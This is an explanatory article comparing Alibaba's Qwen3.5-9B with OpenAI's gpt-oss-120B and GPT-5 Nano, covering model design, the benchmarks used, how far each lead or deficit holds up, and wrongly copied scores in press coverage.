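# Qwen3.5-9B benchmark results against gpt-oss-120B and GPT-5 Nano

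## What are these models, and what do the tests measure?

Qwen3.5-9B is a language model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company. It takes in text, images and video and produces text. Alibaba released it on 2 March 2026 with three smaller models, Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-2B and Qwen3.5-0.8B, and anyone may download all four. The release drew attention because, in Alibaba's published scores, the 9B model matched or beat OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is about twelve times its size, on several text tests and scored well above OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano on image tests.

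The four small models completed the Qwen3.5 family, which Alibaba's Qwen team released over two weeks. Its GitHub repository lists the flagship Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 16 February, three mid-sized models on 24 February and the small ones on 2 March 2026. Both OpenAI models date from August 2025, so Qwen3.5-9B is seven months newer. None of the three is still new. Qwen's list of releases continues to Qwen3.8 in August 2026, and Europa Press' *Alibaba lanza Qwen4-35B-A3B* (2026) reports an open model from the next generation that runs on a single graphics processor.

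### The three models

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and write one token at a time. A model's parameters are the numbers it learned in training, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, lists Qwen3.5-9B at 9.7 billion parameters in *Qwen3.5 9B (Reasoning) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*. The "9B" in the name fits the text-handling part alone. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026), in *dQwen3.5*, counted 8.95 billion parameters after removing the vision components and an auxiliary part that predicts several tokens ahead.

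Qwen3.5-9B is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token. gpt-oss-120B is a mixture of experts, meaning it uses only some of its parameters for each token. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each of the model's 36 layers contains 128 small networks, called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts, the four with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. The model has 116.8 billion parameters, but only 5.1 billion are active, or used, for each token.

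Qwen3.5-9B has fewer total parameters than gpt-oss-120B but uses more of them on each token. OpenAI's count of active parameters for gpt-oss-120B includes the table that turns the model's final state into a choice of token but excludes the table that turns incoming tokens into numbers. By the same rule, the counts in Xue and colleagues' paper give the text part of Qwen3.5-9B about 7.9 billion active parameters.

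Total size still determines how much memory a model needs. Alibaba distributes Qwen3.5-9B at two bytes per parameter, or roughly 19 gigabytes, and Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) estimates that a version compressed to four bits per parameter needs about 6 gigabytes. A good laptop can hold the compressed version. OpenAI compressed the experts of gpt-oss-120B to 4.25 bits per parameter before release, but the file still takes up about 61 gibibytes, which fits on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory.

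Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-120B are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. Their Apache 2.0 licence permits commercial use and modification. GPT-5 Nano is closed, so customers send requests to OpenAI's servers. OpenAI's *GPT-5 nano* describes it as the fastest and cheapest version of GPT-5, suited to summarising and classifying, and now lists the August 2025 version as deprecated. LLM Stats' *GPT-5 nano*, an entry in a catalogue of models, lists its parameter count as "unknown". OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size, so if Qwen3.5-9B outscores it, we can't tell whether it has beaten a larger or smaller model.

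| | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 2 March 2026 | 5 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 |
| Input | Text, images, video | Text | Text, images |
| Total parameters | 9.7 billion | 116.8 billion | Undisclosed |
| Active parameters | All (dense) | 5.1 billion | Undisclosed |
| Weights | Open | Open | Closed |
| Reasoning | On or off | Low, medium or high | Yes |
| Longest input (context window) | 262,000 tokens | 131,000 tokens | 400,000 tokens |

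All three models can reason, meaning they can write out intermediate steps before answering, which uses more tokens and time. Users of Qwen3.5-9B can switch reasoning on or off. gpt-oss-120B has three levels of reasoning effort, which the user sets with a line in the instructions, and the level can greatly affect its scores. On the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics contest, OpenAI measured 50.4% at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high, with the same parameters and no outside tools. A score for gpt-oss-120B is therefore hard to interpret without the effort level. OpenAI's headline results all use the high setting.

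### How Qwen3.5-9B handles text

Nearly all language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. In full attention, the model compares each token with every token before it and draws information from the ones that match. This gives the model direct access to anything earlier in the text, but computation grows with the square of the text's length, and the stored record of past tokens grows with every token.

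Qwen3.5-9B uses full attention in only 8 of its 32 layers. The other 24 use Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, whose computation grows in proportion to input length. Each group of four layers has three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one full-attention layer. The 4B model has the same number of layers of each kind, and the two smallest models each have 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers.

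A Gated DeltaNet layer has no growing record of past tokens. It has a memory of fixed size, a matrix S that links "keys" (what a piece of information is about) to "values" (the information itself). The Qwen Team's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026), a report on a later model that kept this design, sets out the update. For each new token the layer computes a key k, a value v, a query q and two numbers between 0 and 1, α and β. Then four things happen:

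1. The old memory fades a little, from S to αS.
2. The layer looks up what the faded memory already holds under the key k and subtracts it from the new value, which leaves an error e = v − (αS)ᵀk.
3. It writes a share of that error back, so that the new memory is αS + βkeᵀ.
4. It reads the new memory with the query q, and the result is the layer's output for that token, before some final scaling.

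In the second step, the layer writes only the difference between the new value and what is already stored for that key, so a repeated key corrects its existing entry. Simpler kinds of linear attention add every new value on top of the old ones, which fills the memory with overlapping entries.

But a fixed-size memory can't hold a long text word for word, so the remaining layers use full attention, which can still retrieve an exact name or number from far back. The Qwen Team tested this mix by training three versions of a 25-billion-parameter model. The version with full attention in one layer out of four and Gated DeltaNet in the rest averaged 53.8% over nine benchmarks. The version with full attention in every layer averaged 49.9% and did better only on EvalPlus, a coding test. The third version, which replaced Gated DeltaNet with attention to the nearest 128 tokens, averaged 51.2%. These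 test models were mixtures of experts at an early stage of training, so the results support the layer pattern in general but are weaker evidence about the 9B model in particular.

gpt-oss-120B economises too, in a plainer way. Its layers alternate between full attention and attention to a window of 128 tokens.

### Dense, not a mixture of experts

Some press coverage got the design wrong. VentureBeat wrote on release day that the small models combine Gated DeltaNet with a sparse mixture of experts and activate only the necessary parts of the network for each task. In the newsletter The Batch, the subtitle of *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* calls the whole family mixtures of experts, down to models with fewer than a billion parameters. The text of the article, however, reads "mixture-of-experts or dense".

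Artificial Analysis describes all four small models as dense. The documentation for TransformerLens, a tool for studying the internals of models, supports this. Its page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.qwen3_5 module* describes a Qwen3.5 design with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer and a "dense gated MLP", a single block where a mixture-of-experts model would have several experts. Alibaba's naming is also consistent with this. The "A17B" in "397B-A17B" means 17 billion active parameters, and the names of the dense models have no such figure.

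The mistake probably began with Alibaba's publicity. When Alibaba (2026) announced the first Qwen3.5 model in February, it correctly described that model, the flagship, as a mixture of experts. Qwen's repository then applied the description to the whole family under the heading "Efficient Hybrid Architecture". VentureBeat's article uses the same three words, also capitalized.

The error affects the comparison because if Qwen3.5-9B were a mixture of experts, it would use only a small fraction of its 9 billion parameters for each token. Matching gpt-oss-120B that way would be far more surprising than the result Alibaba reported.

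### The twelve tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Alibaba reported dozens of them for the Qwen3.5 family, and twelve make up most of the comparison with the OpenAI models. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.5*, the February post on the flagship, puts MMLU-Pro and C-Eval under knowledge, IFEval and IFBench under instruction following, GPQA under science, HMMT and LiveCodeBench under reasoning, MMMLU under multilingual ability, and the last four under various kinds of vision. The sizes below are for the public test sets.

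| Test | What a question looks like | How scoring works | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | A graduate-level problem in biology, physics or chemistry, with four options | Share of correct choices | 198 questions |
| MMLU-Pro | An exam question from one of 14 fields, such as law or engineering, with up to ten options | Share of correct choices | About 12,000 questions |
| C-Eval | A Chinese exam question, from middle-school to professional level, with four options | Share of correct choices | 13,948 questions |
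| MMMLU | A question from MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, in one of 14 languages other than English | Share of correct choices, averaged over the languages | 14,042 questions per language |
| IFEval | A writing request with conditions attached, such as a minimum length or a ban on commas | A program checks each condition | 541 requests |
| IFBench | The same, with 58 less familiar kinds of condition | A program checks each condition | About 300 requests |
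| HMMT | A problem from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for school pupils | Final answer right or wrong, no marks for the working | 30 problems per contest |
| LiveCodeBench | A programming problem from a contest website | The model's code must pass every hidden test case | 1,055 problems in version 6 |
| MMMU-Pro | A university-level question about a chart, diagram or other picture, with up to ten options | Share of correct choices | 1,730 questions, each in two forms |
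| MathVision | A contest mathematics problem that depends on a figure | Final answer right or wrong | 3,040 problems |
| OmniDocBench | An image of a page, for the model to turn into text, tables and formulas | Closeness to a correct transcription, out of 100 | 1,355 pages in version 1.5 |
| Video-MME | A four-option question about a video that lasts between a few seconds and an hour | Share of correct choices, with or without subtitles | 2,700 questions on 900 videos |

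Equal percentages on different tests don't mean equal ability. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond and Video-MME, a little over 10% on MMLU-Pro, and close to 0% on HMMT and LiveCodeBench. GPQA Diamond questions were also selected for difficulty. Specialists wrote them, and the set includes only those that two other specialists answered correctly and most skilled people from other fields got wrong, even with web access.

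Large models already score near the maximum on some of these tests, which makes them hard to tell apart. The six large models in Alibaba Cloud's February post score between 90.9 and 94.8 on IFEval, and between 58.0 and 76.5 on IFBench. Both tests measure whether a model follows the user's instructions, but IFBench separates the models much better because it was built with conditions that model builders had not already trained for. C-Eval scores are as close together as IFEval scores, with all six models between 90.5 and 94.0.

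LiveCodeBench includes the date of each problem so that testers can avoid contamination by leaving out any that might have been in a model's training data. Many testers therefore use only problems from the most recent months, and two scores on "LiveCodeBench v6" may be based on different sets of problems.

Even multiple-choice scoring involves judgement, because a model answers in sentences and a program has to find the chosen letter in them. For MMMLU, OpenAI stripped out formatting and searched for translations of the word "Answer" in each language. If the program misses some answers, the score falls even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI reports an MMMLU average of 81.3 for gpt-oss-120B at high effort, while Alibaba's table gives the same model 78.2. Differences in scoring may explain part of the gap, but a lower effort setting would also lower the score, since OpenAI's figure for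 medium effort is 79.3.

The wording of the prompt can also affect a model's score. On MathVision, Alibaba gave its flagship one fixed instruction, to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box. It ran the competing models with and without the box instruction and reported the better result, which could only favour the competitors.

GPT-5 Nano replaces gpt-oss-120B as the comparison model on the vision tests (MMMU-Pro, MathVision, OmniDocBench and Video-MME) because gpt-oss-120B doesn't accept images. GPT-5 Nano doesn't accept video, so testers have to give it still frames for Video-MME, and its score depends partly on how many frames they pick.

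### "Closing the gap" or "beats"

Alibaba made a fairly modest claim for the 9B model, announcing that it was closing the gap with much larger models, which implies that some gap remained. VentureBeat claimed in its headline that the model beat gpt-oss-120B, and The Batch claimed in its headline that Qwen3.5 outperformed bigger models. Paul Couvert, an AI educator quoted by VentureBeat, used the weaker phrase "as good as".

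VentureBeat also wrote that the 9B model outperforms its rival on "key third-party benchmarks". Outside groups did write the questions, but the phrase is easy to misread as meaning that they also ran the tests. Alibaba ran its own model on them and chose which results to publish. The Batch was more careful and noted that Alibaba did the testing.

The Batch's article also qualifies its headline, reporting that Qwen3.5-9B did better than gpt-oss-120B on most of the language benchmarks, "except reasoning and coding tasks". In Alibaba's grouping, that exception covers HMMT and LiveCodeBench, the two text tests in the table where a model must work out an answer without being given options.

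## How did Qwen3.5-9B score against gpt-oss-120B?

In Alibaba's published results, Qwen3.5-9B scores higher than gpt-oss-120B on tests of knowledge, science, languages and long documents, and lower on competition mathematics and programming. Each model scores higher on one of the two instruction-following tests. Most of the 9B's leads are three points or less.

Alibaba's scores for gpt-oss-120B appear on Qwen's page for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model released six days before the 9B. VentureBeat printed Qwen3.5-9B's scores on GPQA Diamond, MMMLU and HMMT. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, lists the 9B's official scores on MMLU-Pro and IFEval. LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* lists its scores on C-Eval and on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the older MMLU exam. The 9B's scores on IFBench and LongBench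 v2 appear on websites that collect scores from elsewhere, so they are less certain, and the table marks them with an asterisk.

| Kind of task | Test | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 82.5 | 80.8 | +1.7 |
| Knowledge | MMLU-Redux | 91.1 | 91.0 | +0.1 |
| Knowledge, in Chinese | C-Eval | 88.2 | 76.2 | +12.0 |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 81.7 | 80.1 | +1.6 |
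| Knowledge, in 14 languages | MMMLU | 81.2 | 78.2 | +3.0 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 91.5 | 88.9 | +2.6 |
| Following instructions | IFBench | 64.5* | 69.0 | −4.5 |
| Long documents | LongBench v2 | 55.2* | 48.2 | +7.0 |
| Mathematics | HMMT, February 2025 | 83.2 | 90.0 | −6.8 |
| Programming | LiveCodeBench v6 | No press figure | 82.7 | Behind |

Alibaba seems to have taken some of the gpt-oss-120B scores from tests that others ran. Alibaba's 80.1 on GPQA Diamond matches OpenAI's result at high reasoning effort, which The Batch reported in *The Re-Opening of OpenAI*. LLMBase's *Model Comparison*, another catalogue of scores, lists the same scores as Alibaba for gpt-oss-120B on MMLU-Pro (80.8) and IFBench (69.0), also at high effort. On at least those three tests, Qwen3.5-9B was probably compared with gpt-oss-120B at its strongest setting.

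### Knowledge and science

VentureBeat supported its headline with results on two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MMMLU. On GPQA Diamond, the 9B led by 1.6 points, or about three of the 198 questions. The 9B's score looks sound, since Lorup (2026) measured 82.1% for the same model in *Concise-9B*. That is also high for a model that runs on a laptop. OpenAI's closed reasoning models o4-mini and o3 scored 81.4% and 83.3% in the company's own tests.

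The lead on MMLU-Pro is about the same size, but that test has about 12,000 questions, so the lead is roughly 200 more correct answers. The models are level on MMLU-Redux.

A model stores knowledge in its parameters, so gpt-oss-120B, which has twelve times as many as Qwen3.5-9B, should store more. These exams may not detect the difference well, because they mostly cover textbook material, which appears so often in training data that a small model can learn it too.

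But gpt-oss-120B also seems weak on knowledge for its size, which partly explains why Qwen3.5-9B looks surprisingly strong against it. On SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level questions from a much wider range of fields than GPQA, Qwen's page lists gpt-oss-120B at 54.6 and Qwen3-235B-A22B, an older Alibaba model with twice as many parameters, at 64.9. The same two models are only a point apart on GPQA Diamond. So gpt-oss-120B keeps up with larger models on questions that require careful reasoning in a few sciences, but falls behind when the questions cover many fields. Lorup measured 59.0% for Qwen3.5-9B on a sample of 600 SuperGPQA questions, which is higher than gpt-oss-120B's 54.6, though the comparison is rough because the samples differ.

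### Why the gap is so large on Chinese exams

The 12-point lead on C-Eval is by far the biggest in the table. The lead on MMLU-Redux is only 0.1 points, even though both benchmarks consist of four-option exam questions, so something specific to Chinese exams must account for most of the difference.

Reading Chinese doesn't seem to be the problem for gpt-oss-120B. On FullStackBench, a programming test with English and Chinese versions, Qwen's page lists its scores as 58.9 in English and 60.4 in Chinese. All three of Alibaba's mid-sized Qwen3.5 models scored lower in Chinese than in English.

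The content of the exams is a more likely cause. Chinese school and professional exams cover Chinese law, history and literature, and most writing on those subjects is in Chinese, so a model trained on more Chinese text will know more about them. That text probably also contains more practice exams, with questions similar or even identical to those in C-Eval. A Chinese laboratory also has Chinese customers, which gives it a reason to check such exams during development and fix weaknesses. These explanations are hard to confirm for Qwen3.5-9B because, as *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* notes, Alibaba hasn't disclosed the training data.

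GPT-5-mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, shows the same pattern. It scored 93.7 on MMLU-Redux, nearly level with the 93.8 of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, but 82.2 on C-Eval, where the Alibaba model scored 92.1.

The advantage nearly disappears among the largest models. In Alibaba Cloud's results, its flagship Qwen3.5-397B-A17B scored 93.0 on C-Eval, against 93.4 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 92.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 90.5 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An American model can evidently do well on Chinese exams if it is big enough or trained on enough Chinese material.

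Qwen3.5-9B does beat gpt-oss-120B on C-Eval, which matters to someone who needs a model to answer questions about China. But the result is weak evidence of which model is more capable in general, and most of Qwen3.5-9B's advantage in an average of the table's scores would come from this one test.

### Other languages

Qwen3.5-9B's lead on MMMLU, the other main result VentureBeat reported, is less certain. Its score of 81.2 is higher than the one Alibaba reports for gpt-oss-120B but 0.1 points lower than the one OpenAI reports.

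Still, other results suggest that gpt-oss-120B compares less well with other models outside English. It beat Qwen3-235B-A22B by 90.0 to 85.1 on the February 2025 HMMT contest, which is in English, but lost to it by 54.0 to 60.1 on PolyMATH, a set of mathematics problems in many languages. On INCLUDE, which has exam questions from many countries in their own languages, gpt-oss-120B scored 74.0 and GPT-5-mini 81.8, so the weakness isn't common to all of OpenAI's models.

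These figures also come from Alibaba's table. If Alibaba's scoring missed some of gpt-oss-120B's correct answers on MMMLU, it may have missed some on the other multilingual tests too. A developer who cares about one language would do better to try both models in it.

### Following instructions

Qwen3.5-9B scored below gpt-oss-120B on IFBench, contrary to a common claim that it matches or beats the larger model on both C-Eval and IFBench. Alibaba's IFBench figure for gpt-oss-120B is 69.0, and the figure in circulation for the 9B is 64.5.

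The 9B's score has no first-hand source, but the scores of larger Qwen3.5 models make it believable. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters, scored 70.2 on IFBench, just above gpt-oss-120B. The 9B would have needed to score within about a point of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to match gpt-oss-120B.

The 9B leads by 91.5 to 88.9 on IFEval, which has more familiar conditions. A good IFEval score doesn't always carry over to IFBench, and Qwen3-235B-A22B is the clearest example. It scored 87.8 on IFEval, about a point below gpt-oss-120B, and 51.7 on IFBench, more than 17 points below. Alibaba has since closed most of that IFBench gap, even in a model as small as the 9B. But gpt-oss-120B still scores higher on IFBench, which is the better guide for a user with unusual requirements.

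IFEval and IFBench mostly test single requests. MultiChallenge tests whether a model keeps track of instructions and facts over several turns of conversation. gpt-oss-120B scores 45.3 on it, well below Qwen3.5-27B (60.8) and GPT-5-mini (59.0). VentureBeat and The Batch report no MultiChallenge score for the 9B. gpt-oss-120B's low score is a reason not to treat IFBench as a full measure of instruction following.

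### Long documents

LongBench v2 consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The reported scores are 55.2 for Qwen3.5-9B and 48.2 for gpt-oss-120B. This 7.0-point lead is the second largest in the table.

The 9B's figure is again second-hand, but results on a similar test, AA-LCR from Artificial Analysis, support it. AA-LCR requires a model to combine information from several long documents. Alibaba lists gpt-oss-120B at 50.7 and its own mid-sized Qwen3.5 models between 58.5 and 66.9. LLMBase lists even the smaller Qwen3.5-4B at 55.7, so the 9B probably beats gpt-oss-120B too.

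gpt-oss-120B accepts at most 131,000 tokens, half as many as Qwen3.5-9B, so a tester has to shorten any document that exceeds the limit, and the answer may be in the part that goes. The short attention window in half of gpt-oss-120B's layers may also play a role. How much each company trained its model on long texts probably matters at least as much, and neither has published enough to tell.

### Competition mathematics

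On the February 2025 HMMT contest, gpt-oss-120B scored 90.0 and Qwen3.5-9B scored 83.2, equivalent to 27 and about 25 correct answers out of 30. VentureBeat cited the 9B's score as proof of "mathematical prowess" without mentioning that gpt-oss-120B scored higher, although it did report gpt-oss-120B's scores on both of the tests where the 9B scored higher.

Alibaba also tested models on the November 2025 contest, where gpt-oss-120B again scored 90.0. VentureBeat reports no November score for the 9B. The Batch says the 9B trailed on reasoning tasks, which suggests that it also scored lower on this contest.

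Contest problems may be harder for a small model than exam questions because the solutions are long and the answer has to be exactly right. Suppose a solution takes 30 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99.5% of the time will solve about 86% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time will solve about 74%. Real models can go back and correct mistakes, which reduces the effect. Mistakes matter even less on a multiple-choice exam, because a partly wrong argument may still lead to the right answer.

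Alibaba's own models fit this account fairly well. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B are both dense and belong to the same family, so the difference between them gives some idea of what a smaller size costs:

| Test | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-9B | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench | 76.5 | 64.5* | 12.0 |
| HMMT, February 2025 | 92.0 | 83.2 | 8.8 |
| LongBench v2 | 60.6 | 55.2* | 5.4 |
| MMMLU | 85.9 | 81.2 | 4.7 |
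| GPQA Diamond | 85.5 | 81.7 | 3.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1 | 82.5 | 3.6 |
| IFEval | 95.0 | 91.5 | 3.5 |
| C-Eval | 90.5 | 88.2 | 2.3 |
| MMLU-Redux | 93.2 | 91.1 | 2.1 |

The 9B falls furthest behind the 27B on IFBench and HMMT, the two tests in this list where it also scores below gpt-oss-120B. The 27B beats gpt-oss-120B on both. On exam-style tests, the 9B scores only two to five points below the 27B and still beats gpt-oss-120B. Some of these small gaps understate the difference between the two Qwen models, because scores near 100 have less room to differ. Even so, the pattern suggests that Alibaba's training carries over to a small model quite well for exam questions and less well for contest mathematics and unfamiliar instructions.

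Reasoning effort could change the result for an ordinary user. At low effort, gpt-oss-120B loses almost half its score on AIME, the other mathematics contest. If its HMMT score falls by a similar proportion, someone who runs it at low effort will find Qwen3.5-9B better at mathematics.

### Programming

The Batch reported, without giving scores, that gpt-oss-120B kept its lead in coding. Alibaba reported a score of 82.7 for gpt-oss-120B on LiveCodeBench v6. Neither The Batch nor VentureBeat published Qwen3.5-9B's score, so how far the model trailed is unclear from the press coverage.

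The results of Alibaba's mid-sized models show how high the bar was. All three are larger than the 9B, and all three lost to gpt-oss-120B on LiveCodeBench:

| Test | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 82.7 | 78.9 | 80.7 | 74.6 |
| OJBench | 41.5 | 39.5 | 40.1 | 36.0 |
| Codeforces rating | 2157 | 2100 | 1899 | 2028 |
| FullStackBench, English | 58.9 | 62.6 | 60.1 | 58.1 |
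| SWE-bench Verified | 62.0 | 72.0 | 72.4 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 18.7 | 49.4 | 41.6 | 40.5 |

The first three rows cover contest programming. OJBench uses harder contest problems than LiveCodeBench, and the Codeforces figure is a chess-style rating that Alibaba calculated from its own selection of problems. gpt-oss-120B outscores both the 9B and a Qwen model of about its own total size on all three. On LiveCodeBench, it also outscores every mid-sized Qwen3.5 model.

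Larger models tend to do better on this kind of problem. *Multi-LCB* (2026), which extends LiveCodeBench to twelve programming languages, includes three dense models from Alibaba's previous generation. In Python, Qwen3-8B solved 63.1% of the problems, Qwen3-14B 68.4% and Qwen3-32B 73.4%, a gain of about five points each time the size roughly doubled. gpt-oss-120B solved 71.8% even at low effort. Qwen3.5-9B is newer than Qwen3-8B and probably better at programming, but it would have to beat that model by about nine points to match gpt-oss-120B's low-effort score.

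Alibaba's table may understate the gap. LLMBase lists gpt-oss-120B at 87.8% on LiveCodeBench at high effort, five points higher than Alibaba's figure. The two scores may come from different sets of problems, so both could be correct.

The last two rows of the table cover SWE-bench Verified, which requires a model to fix real faults in existing software, and Terminal-Bench 2, which requires it to complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. All three larger Qwen models beat gpt-oss-120B on both, by more than 20 points on Terminal-Bench 2. OpenAI's model is strong at short, self-contained puzzles but much weaker when it has to work through a task with tools. The 9B's loss on contest problems therefore doesn't show that it is worse at all software work. We also can't assume that it shares the larger Qwen models' advantage, because long tasks with tools are demanding and the press reports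 give no score for the 9B on either test.

### Wrong figures in circulation

Several widely copied scores make the 9B look better than Alibaba's results do. The most common error is in the GPQA Diamond scores. Qwen-Image-2512's *Qwen3.5-9B* (2026), a guide to the release, compares the 9B's 81.7 with 71.5 for gpt-oss-120B, but 71.5 is the score for gpt-oss-20b, the smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day. The Batch's report on OpenAI's release gives 80.1% for the 120B model and 71.5% for the 20B, and LLM Stats also lists 71.5 for the 20B.

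With the correct number, Qwen3.5-9B leads gpt-oss-120B by 1.6 points, or about three questions. The mistake increases that lead to 10.2 points, or about 20 questions, which would be a decisive win over a model twelve times its size.

The other frequent error is to report the 9B's loss in mathematics as a win. ApX's *Qwen3.5-9B*, an entry in a catalogue of models, lists 90% on both HMMT contests and 82.7% on LiveCodeBench v6, but all three scores are gpt-oss-120B's. The entry gives the 9B's correct scores for MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so whoever compiled it probably started copying from the wrong column partway down a table. Lyubimova's article for the website Aigazine likewise reported 90.0 as the 9B's highest score in mathematics.

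A quick comparison with the larger Qwen models would have raised doubts that the 9B scored 82.7 on LiveCodeBench. That score would have put it above Qwen3.5-27B, which has the same design and three times as many parameters.

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* correctly lists the 9B's MMLU-Pro and IFEval scores, but the same table gives it 51.2 on MATH-500, a set of 500 school-contest problems. That score is too low to be a fair measure of its ability. The table lists Qwen3-0.6B, an older model about a fifteenth of the size, at 55.2. Lorup tested the 9B on 476 problems from the collection that MATH-500 samples, and it solved 98.1% of them. It used an average of 12,700 tokens per problem, so in the test that produced the 51.2, a length limit may have cut the model off before it reached an answer.

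## How did it score against GPT-5 Nano on images, documents and video?

In Alibaba's results, Qwen3.5-9B leads GPT-5 Nano by 13 to 17 points on four well-known visual tests. Most of its leads over gpt-oss-120B on text are three points or less. OpenAI's own published GPT-5 Nano score on one of the four visual tests, MMMU-Pro, reduces Qwen's lead on that test from 13 points to between 7 and 8.

gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI describes as "text-only", has no part in these comparisons, and reports that the small Qwen models beat it on visual tests are wrong. The mistake is easy to make because headlines such as *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks* put two separate claims side by side. The bigger model that the 9B outperformed was gpt-oss-120B, on text. On vision, Alibaba compared the 9B with GPT-5 Nano and with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a low-cost closed model from Google.

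| Test | Task | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5 Nano | Lead over GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions about pictures | 70.1 | 57.2 | 12.9 | 59.7 |
| MathVision | Contest mathematics with figures | 78.9* | 62.2 | 16.7 | No press figure |
| MathVista | Mathematics with charts, diagrams and photographs | 85.7* | 71.5 | 14.2 | No press figure |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos, with subtitles | 84.5 | 71.7* | 12.8 | 74.6 |
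| OmniDocBench v1.5 | Transcribing document pages | 87.7 | No press figure | Unknown | No press figure |

The scores for the Google model and the 9B's scores without an asterisk come from VentureBeat. The three scores with an asterisk are attributed to Alibaba, but neither VentureBeat nor The Batch quotes them.

Qwen3.5-9B's 12.9-point lead over GPT-5 Nano on MMMU-Pro amounts to more than 220 of the 1,730 questions, and its 16.7-point lead on MathVision to about 500 of 3,040. VentureBeat gives Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's scores on two tests. That model did slightly better than GPT-5 Nano on both, but the 9B still led it by about ten points on each.

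An outside test supports the 9B's score on MMMU-Pro. Artificial Analysis measured 69.2%, only about 16 questions short of Alibaba's figure.

### Which reasoning setting did GPT-5 Nano use?

GPT-5 Nano has four levels of reasoning effort: minimal, low, medium and high. Medium is the default, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025). VentureBeat and The Batch don't mention which level Alibaba used.

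The GPT-5 Nano scores in the March comparison almost certainly come from high-effort runs. Alibaba's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (November 2025), which covers the vision models that came before Qwen3.5, includes tests of GPT-5 Nano at high and minimal effort. The high-effort scores are 57.2 on MMMU-Pro, 62.2 on MathVision and 71.5 on MathVista. The March comparison has exactly the same figures, so Alibaba seems to have reused them.

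| Test | Qwen3-VL-8B, reasoning | GPT-5 Nano, high effort | Qwen3-VL-8B, no reasoning | GPT-5 Nano, minimal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 60.4 | 57.2 | 55.9 | 36.5 |
| MathVision | 62.7 | 62.2 | 53.9 | 33.2 |
| MathVista | 81.4 | 71.5 | 77.2 | 40.9 |
| Video-MME, no subtitles | 71.8 | 66.2 | 71.4 | 49.4 |

Alibaba compared Qwen3.5-9B with GPT-5 Nano at its highest reasoning effort, which was fair to OpenAI. A customer who leaves the effort at medium will probably get lower scores. At minimal effort, GPT-5 Nano loses almost half its MathVision score.

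Without reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B lost only 4.5 points on MMMU-Pro, while GPT-5 Nano lost 20.7. If the 9B behaves like its predecessor, its lead over GPT-5 Nano will be even larger when people turn reasoning off to get quick answers. That isn't certain, because Qwen3-VL came as separate reasoning and non-reasoning models, whereas the 9B is one model that can run with reasoning on or off.

The lead is also new. In the November results, Qwen3-VL-8B was only 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5 Nano on MMMU-Pro and half a point ahead on MathVision. Four months later, Alibaba had a much better model of about the same size, and GPT-5 Nano's scores hadn't changed.

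Alibaba has published little about how it made this improvement. According to VentureBeat, Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 on images and text together, whereas earlier generations attached a vision component to a text model. The Batch reports that Alibaba also used far more image-and-text data than for Qwen3. Better general reasoning may account for part of the gain, especially on MathVision, where a model has to solve a contest problem as well as read the figure correctly.

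### OpenAI's own scores for GPT-5 Nano

OpenAI published visual scores for GPT-5 Nano at high effort when it released the model. Five of the tests also appear in Alibaba's November report:

| Test | Task | OpenAI's score | Alibaba's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | An older version of MMMU-Pro | 75.6 | 75.8 | −0.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | University-level questions about pictures | 62.6 | 57.2 | +5.4 |
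| VideoMMMU | Learning from lecture videos | 66.8 | 63.0 | +3.8 |
| ERQA | Spatial questions of the kind a robot faces | 50.1 | 45.8 | +4.3 |
| CharXiv reasoning | Questions about charts in scientific papers | 62.7 | 50.1 | +12.6 |

The CharXiv scores aren't comparable, because OpenAI let the model run Python code on that test. The difference on MMMU-Pro is harder to explain. OpenAI averaged the test's two forms, one with the question as text beside the picture and one with the question inside the picture. Alibaba may have weighted the forms, worded its instructions or extracted the answers differently.

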